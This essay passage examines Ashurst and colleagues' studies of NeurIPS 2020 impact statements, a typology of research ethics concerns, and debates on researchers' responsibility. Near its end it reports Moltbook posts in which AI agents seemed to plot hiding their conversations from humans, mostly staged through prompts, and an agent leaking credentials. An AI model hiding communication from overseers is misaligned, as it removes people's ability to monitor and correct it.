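At the other extreme, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had a statement of 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors contributed mainly by analysing these questions. The statement alone raised the mean length for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340.

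Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database of related English words, to see whether authors gave good and bad effects equal attention. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The difference was proportionally larger between synonyms of "strength" (1.3) and synonyms of "limitation" (0.6).

The team called these counts a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any synonym of "positive", and an author can describe a harm just as indirectly. A more informative figure may be that 20% of the statements contained no synonym of "negative". Opt-outs can explain at most half of these, so in roughly a tenth or more of all papers, the authors attempted a statement but used no such word.

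### Which predictions the evidence supports

Ashurst and colleagues found evidence for two of the four hoped-for benefits, reflection and coordination. Their evidence for reflection was that 90% of papers included an attempted statement, that a few of these statements were long and careful, and that some supporters of the rule said in the survey the thought process was the most valuable part. The long statements are good evidence that some authors thought hard about the issues. The 90% figure is weaker evidence, since an author can fill a paragraph without much thought, and a theorist who thinks carefully may conclude that there is little to say.

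For coordination, they looked at which concerns came up most often. "Privacy" appeared 403 times across the statements, "fairness" 243 times and "safety" 202 times. These counts don't measure how many authors raised each concern, because one author may use a word repeatedly. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues avoided this problem by reading a sample of 300 statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, they found concerns about bias in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on labour in only 6%. Such figures can help the field see which concerns it recognises and which it neglects.

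The impact statements mostly reflect the views of researchers in a few places. About two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution and 13% had one at Google, while only three had an author in Africa. Ashurst and colleagues warned that any bias at the most prolific institutions would strongly affect the statements as a whole.

They also cited the survey as a sign that the rule had led some authors to seek outside support, giving a figure of 16%, or six of the 37 respondents. Abuhamad and Rheault say only that this group took "different approaches", such as accepting support or asking for it, so the number who sought support may be lower.

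Ashurst and colleagues found evidence for two of the six risks, poor quality and the trivialisation of ethics. The evidence for poor quality is stronger, because people who read the statements closely found the same faults. Nanayakkara's team found that some authors left out harms, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly. Some wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

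Boyarskaya and colleagues saw similar problems in preprints of 35 accepted papers. Authors treated a technical advance as a benefit in itself, or took "benefits" to mean benefits for companies and governments. Authors also blamed possible harm on careless engineers or malicious users. One group wrote that if their method failed, it would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". But some authors admitted uncertainty or gave concrete examples, such as crowdworkers who might lose work labelling data. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred, and they read only papers that were already online, so their study shows what kinds of mistakes authors made but not how common they were.

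The main evidence of trivialisation is the large number of very short statements. Ashurst and colleagues said only that one "might" interpret them this way. A short statement could also come from an author who thought a longer one would be speculation.

The dataset cannot settle the other predictions. It does not show whether authors identified harms earlier than others would have, or whether anyone acted on a statement. Ashurst and colleagues noted that measuring resentment or polarisation would need attitude surveys. The dataset also leaves out the roughly 7,600 submissions that NeurIPS did not accept, whose authors may have written worse statements or just weaker papers. With only one year of data and no comparison group, it cannot show how many authors would have discussed the same effects without the rule. The fall to about a third of papers in 2021 suggests many would not have.

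### Three lessons and no verdict

Ashurst and colleagues drew three lessons for similar efforts. The most important is probably to create the right incentives. NeurIPS required the statement but set no standard of quality, so in many ways the process encouraged authors to do the minimum.

Organisers also need to be clear about what they expect. Some authors discussed reproducibility, others wrote only about effects in the next six months or so, and others closely followed the four bullet points in the template. The team suspected that some authors had confused the statement with the impact sections of grant applications, where researchers usually promote their work. The team wanted organisers to say which parts of responsible research each rule is meant to address.

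The third lesson is to be transparent and keep debating what such rules are for, with help from outside experts and people affected by the research. Authors interpreted the 2020 rule in so many ways that Ashurst and colleagues saw no consensus on its purpose.

Ashurst and her coauthors declined to judge the full potential of impact statements on one year, in which researchers had little guidance or warning. This is fair to the general idea, since a field needs time to develop good examples and habits. It may be a little generous to NeurIPS's version of the rule, because Owen and Goldberg had already shown in 2010 how researchers struggle with this task without guidance. NeurIPS dropped the requirement before a second year, so nobody could find out whether authors would have improved with practice.

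## What does Ashurst think machine learning researchers are responsible for?

Authors interpreted "ethics" and "impact" in different ways, which was part of the problem with the 2020 rule. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues tried to address this confusion in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (2022) by sorting ethical concerns about research into three categories and ten components.

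The paper grew out of the workshop at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, which its four authors (Ashurst, Solon Barocas, Rosie Campbell and Deborah Raji) organised with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, that they wanted to examine how concern about harm should affect what researchers study, how they study it, how they judge each other's work and how they publish. Brent Hecht, who co-wrote the 2018 essay, sat on a panel about ethics in peer review. Other panels covered harms from AI research, controversial applications and the publication of language research. Ashurst and her co-authors write in the 2022 paper's acknowledgements that participants' feedback "heavily informed" it.

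### Three categories of concern

Research integrity covers the practices that make findings reliable. Research process harms are those that researchers cause by carrying out a study. The third category, downstream consequences, includes the effects of applications that work as intended as well as accidents and deliberate misuse.

| Category | Component | Example of a problem | One possible remedy |
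|---|---|---|---|
| Research integrity | Misrepresentation and fraud | Fabricated data | Bans by conferences or employers |
| | Reproducibility and replicability | Missing code | Reproducibility checklists |
| | Assumptions and limitations | Silence about bias in a dataset | A compulsory discussion of limitations |
| Research process harms | Research subjects | Use of private data without consent | Institutional review boards |
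| | Workers | Low pay for labelling violent images | Minimum wages set by conferences |
| | Non-participants | Self-driving car tests on public roads | Safety standards |
| | Data and other assets | Use of a dataset without permission | Data protection law |
| Downstream consequences | Choice of research question | A project likely to do more harm than good | Ethics review before funding |
| | Ongoing consideration of impacts | No warning about unsuitable uses | Impact statements |
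| | Mitigation | No work on reducing a known risk | Funding for research on remedies |

Some problems belong in more than one category. Training a large model uses a lot of energy, and the emissions are a research process harm because they affect people outside the study. If the authors don't report how much computing they used, that is also an integrity problem, because other researchers can't tell whether they could afford to repeat the work. Campbell had pointed out at the University of Oxford seminar that the environmental effect grows if many people use the model.

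The Partnership on AI had drawn similar distinctions a year earlier. Ashurst and colleagues mostly added detail, namely the ten components and possible remedies for each.

### Why separate them?

People who argue about "ethical research" may not realize they are discussing different problems. One may be worried about faked results, another about underpaid data workers and a third about surveillance, and no single rule would satisfy all of them.

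Ashurst and colleagues also argue that a rule with an unclear aim is hard to follow. Authors can't tell what a good answer looks like or why they should bother, nobody can write useful guidance, and the organisers can't judge whether the rule worked. The 2020 impact statement requirement had this problem.

Their last reason is that a measure that helps with one issue can make another worse. A method that protects the privacy of research subjects might enable research that invades other people's privacy. Suppose patients agree to share their medical scans because researchers can hide their identities. An insurer could then use a model trained on the scans to guess at the health of people who never consented. The dispute over GPT-2 involved a similar conflict between checking OpenAI's results and limiting misuse, although Ashurst and colleagues don't describe it this way.

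All this seems right, but it is hard to say how much disagreement better definitions would remove. Ashurst and colleagues claim only that confusion causes some of it, and don't try to measure how much. In 2019, OpenAI and critics such as Anima Anandkumar seem to have understood each other well enough, but they still disagreed about whether withholding a model would do any good.

### An example: predicting criminality from faces

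In 2020 Harrisburg University announced that Springer would publish a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". More than 1,000 people signed an open letter against it, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. A passage quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* describes such work as "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research".

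Ashurst and colleagues cite the letter as an example of pressure over which research questions to pursue. They note that critics attack such studies for lacking both scientific merit and moral legitimacy. They did not sort the objections under all three categories, but doing so illustrates how the typology could work.

Research integrity includes the question of whether the system can do what its developers claim. Criminal records show whom the police arrested and the courts convicted, so a model trained on them may learn the habits of police and courts. Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime* quotes Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organisers, who thought an unbiased system was impossible because criminal justice data is "inherently racist". Peer reviewers can assess this kind of objection on ordinary scientific grounds.

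The treatment of the people in the photographs falls under research process harms. A failure in this area led Hashemi and Hall (2020) to retract another study of the same subject, a paper on detecting "criminal tendency" from facial images. They had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using human biometric data, and *Retraction Note* gives no other reason. Approval would have removed this ground for retraction but would not have resolved the doubts about validity.

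Police use of the model is a downstream consequence, and it would be troubling even if the science were sound and everyone pictured had consented. Officers could treat strangers as suspects because of their faces. A more accurate model might be worse in this respect because more police forces would want it.

Separating the objections has a drawback, because they may share a cause. The letter's organisers thought that biased data made the predictions both wrong and harmful to people whom the justice system already treats unfairly. If one committee looks only at validity and another only at harm, both could miss the connection.

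### Which mechanism suits which problem?

Peer review works best for research integrity, because reviewers can check proofs, statistics and whether the evidence supports the claims. But Ashurst and colleagues see gaps even here. Machine learning researchers mostly compare methods on shared benchmarks, so an apparent improvement may reflect the quirks of one dataset and disappear on another. Ashurst and colleagues also question whether ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are enough, because private companies control much of the field's resources.

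In the United States, federally funded research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board, and the criteria include informed consent, the risks to subjects and fair selection. But scholars disagree about whether a study counts as human subjects research if it uses data already collected in the normal course of business. Data workers and bystanders have even weaker protection.

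Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers some of what these boards leave out. Researchers applying for funding write a statement about the project's possible effects on society and any harms from the research process, and a panel reviews it. Applicants must consider "who will be impacted by the technology once it leaves the lab". The review comes before the funding, so researchers can still redesign the project, but it covers only those who apply for that funding. Companies can set up similar reviews, and Microsoft has run an internal ethics review since 2013. Ashurst and colleagues describe these schemes but do not try to assess how well they work.

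Ashurst and colleagues look to legislation and regulation to prevent the misuse of methods, which impact statements can't do. Laws can also protect workers and personal data during the research.

They think downstream consequences are the least well addressed of the three categories. Scientists have spent centuries working out how to make findings reliable, and codes protecting human subjects date from the 1940s. The idea that researchers should consider what others may do with their work is much newer in most fields. Those uses are uncertain and usually involve other people, so it is less clear who is responsible for them. In 2022 few venues required ethics statements, and researchers had not agreed on whether or how to use them.

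### How much should each researcher do?

Ashurst and colleagues suggest that responsibility may depend on how close the research is to deployment and how new it is. On this view, a team building a tool to screen job applicants has more responsibility than a team proving a theorem, and research that makes a new kind of application possible carries more responsibility than a small improvement to an existing method. The point about novelty resembles the Partnership on AI's rule of thumb that effort should match the size of the advance. Ashurst and colleagues don't specify how a conference or funder would apply this.

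They also warn against placing a disproportionate burden on researchers to make up for missing laws on deployed systems. If the law lets police use face recognition however they like, a paragraph written by a doctoral student will not protect anyone. Researchers could use this as an excuse to blame everything on legislators, but Ashurst and colleagues still call it "essential" to consider downstream consequences in certain types of research.

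Ashurst and colleagues' suggestion is hard to apply to general-purpose methods, which can be both very new and very far from deployment. One example is the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) point out in *Atomist or Holist?* that researchers first had success with it in language processing and later came to prefer it in computer vision too. Its inventors had little to consider if distance from deployment matters more, but a great deal if novelty does. Ashurst and colleagues do not say how to weigh the two, and novelty is much easier to recognise in hindsight.

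Ashurst had said at the University of Oxford seminar that even fairly applied work can have a very wide range of uses, because someone can train the same method on new data for a completely different task. She thought this made the effects on society both difficult and important to think about, and it was one reason she wanted specialists from other fields to help.

That seems sensible, since people who know medicine or policing can work out what a method's weaknesses mean for patients or suspects. But most individual authors can't find and pay those experts themselves.

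### Who decides what is responsible?

When the seminar audience raised this question, Ashurst suggested starting from what people with different moral views already agree on, such as avoiding certain kinds of suffering and inequality. She gave human rights as an example of principles that people had written down together.

She also wanted affected communities at the centre of the discussion, including people who might be affected in future, and especially people whom developers have historically not listened to. Researchers would need to explain where the technology may be heading clearly enough for these communities to say what they do and don't want from it.

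Helena Webb, a co-author of Ashurst's 2021 article who also spoke at the seminar, pointed out that people's values can conflict, which raises the question of whose values should take priority. Campbell thought the field could start building institutions before answering that question. Ashurst's shared principles are probably a better guide to the worst cases than to ordinary ones. Two people who both oppose inequality can still disagree about whether a new face recognition method will increase it.

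### The case for academic freedom

Some researchers think downstream consequences are not their job. Greene and colleagues call them "atomists", because they want to keep facts separate from values. Atomists think scientists should report what they find and policymakers should decide what to do about it. "Holists" think that facts and values are inseparable, and that researchers' technical knowledge gives them a duty to warn the public. Greene and colleagues say they are divided themselves, with one mostly atomist, one mostly holist and one in between.

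They set out several arguments for the atomist side. It may make more sense to restrict harmful uses of a technology than the technology itself, since a car can take a sick person to hospital or run someone over. Early restrictions can also end work on ideas that would have improved with time. The chess program Fruit was much weaker than the best human players when it became open source in 2004, but other developers built on its ideas, and later programs are now nearly unbeatable.

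Ethics reviewers can also misjudge technical work. Greene and colleagues say, for example, that reviewers might reject a paper on explaining a language model's behaviour because the model is unfair, even though the method is meant to expose such problems. They add that researchers who fear punishment may start hiding their work from ethicists.

These arguments are strongest against giving reviewers the power to reject papers. Ethical standards are partly subjective, and NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers inconsistently in 2021, so authors have good reason to object if publication depends on reviewers' ethical judgments. The arguments are weaker against asking authors to disclose risks, because authors remain free to publish. They also have little bearing on fraud or consent, so an atomist could accept most of what Ashurst and her co-authors ask for under research integrity and research process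 harms.

The comparison with cars suits general-purpose methods better than specialised ones. A system for identifying criminals by their faces has one obvious use, and its developers chose to work on it. Greene and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer presume their work does more good than harm. But they also think companies should arguably bear the legal and moral responsibility for their innovations, which is close to Ashurst's warning about missing laws.

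### Ashurst's later work

Ashurst now works at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, and her recent publications are more about the use of AI than about research papers. In *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) look at what limits supply and demand for assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to use.

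In 2025 the centre led a report on protecting British AI research from hostile states. According to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, the recommendations included making universities assess the risks of AI research before publishing it. This is the centre's position and not necessarily Ashurst's.

Her LLRX article on the AI agent OpenClaw, *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), is largely about Moltbook, a social network for these agents. People used provocative prompts to stage many of the posts that caused alarm, in which agents seemed to be founding a religion or plotting to hide their conversations from humans. Some people also posted while pretending to be agents. Moltbook did have security problems. Its creator had relied entirely on AI to write the code, and a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

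Ashurst and her co-authors conclude that "we cannot expect everyone to use AI responsibly". They list mischief, along with carelessness and malice, as a cause of risky behaviour, and expect some misuse each time publicly available AI becomes more capable. They want people to question where and how to deploy such tools, and want the tools to be secure by default. They do not discuss whether AI companies should have restricted the models that OpenClaw depends on, so the article is not evidence that Ashurst now favours withholding research.

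The OpenClaw case also suggests that disclosing a risk may do little to reduce it. The documentation warned users that no setup was "perfectly secure", but Cisco noted reports that the agent had leaked credentials, which attackers could steal.
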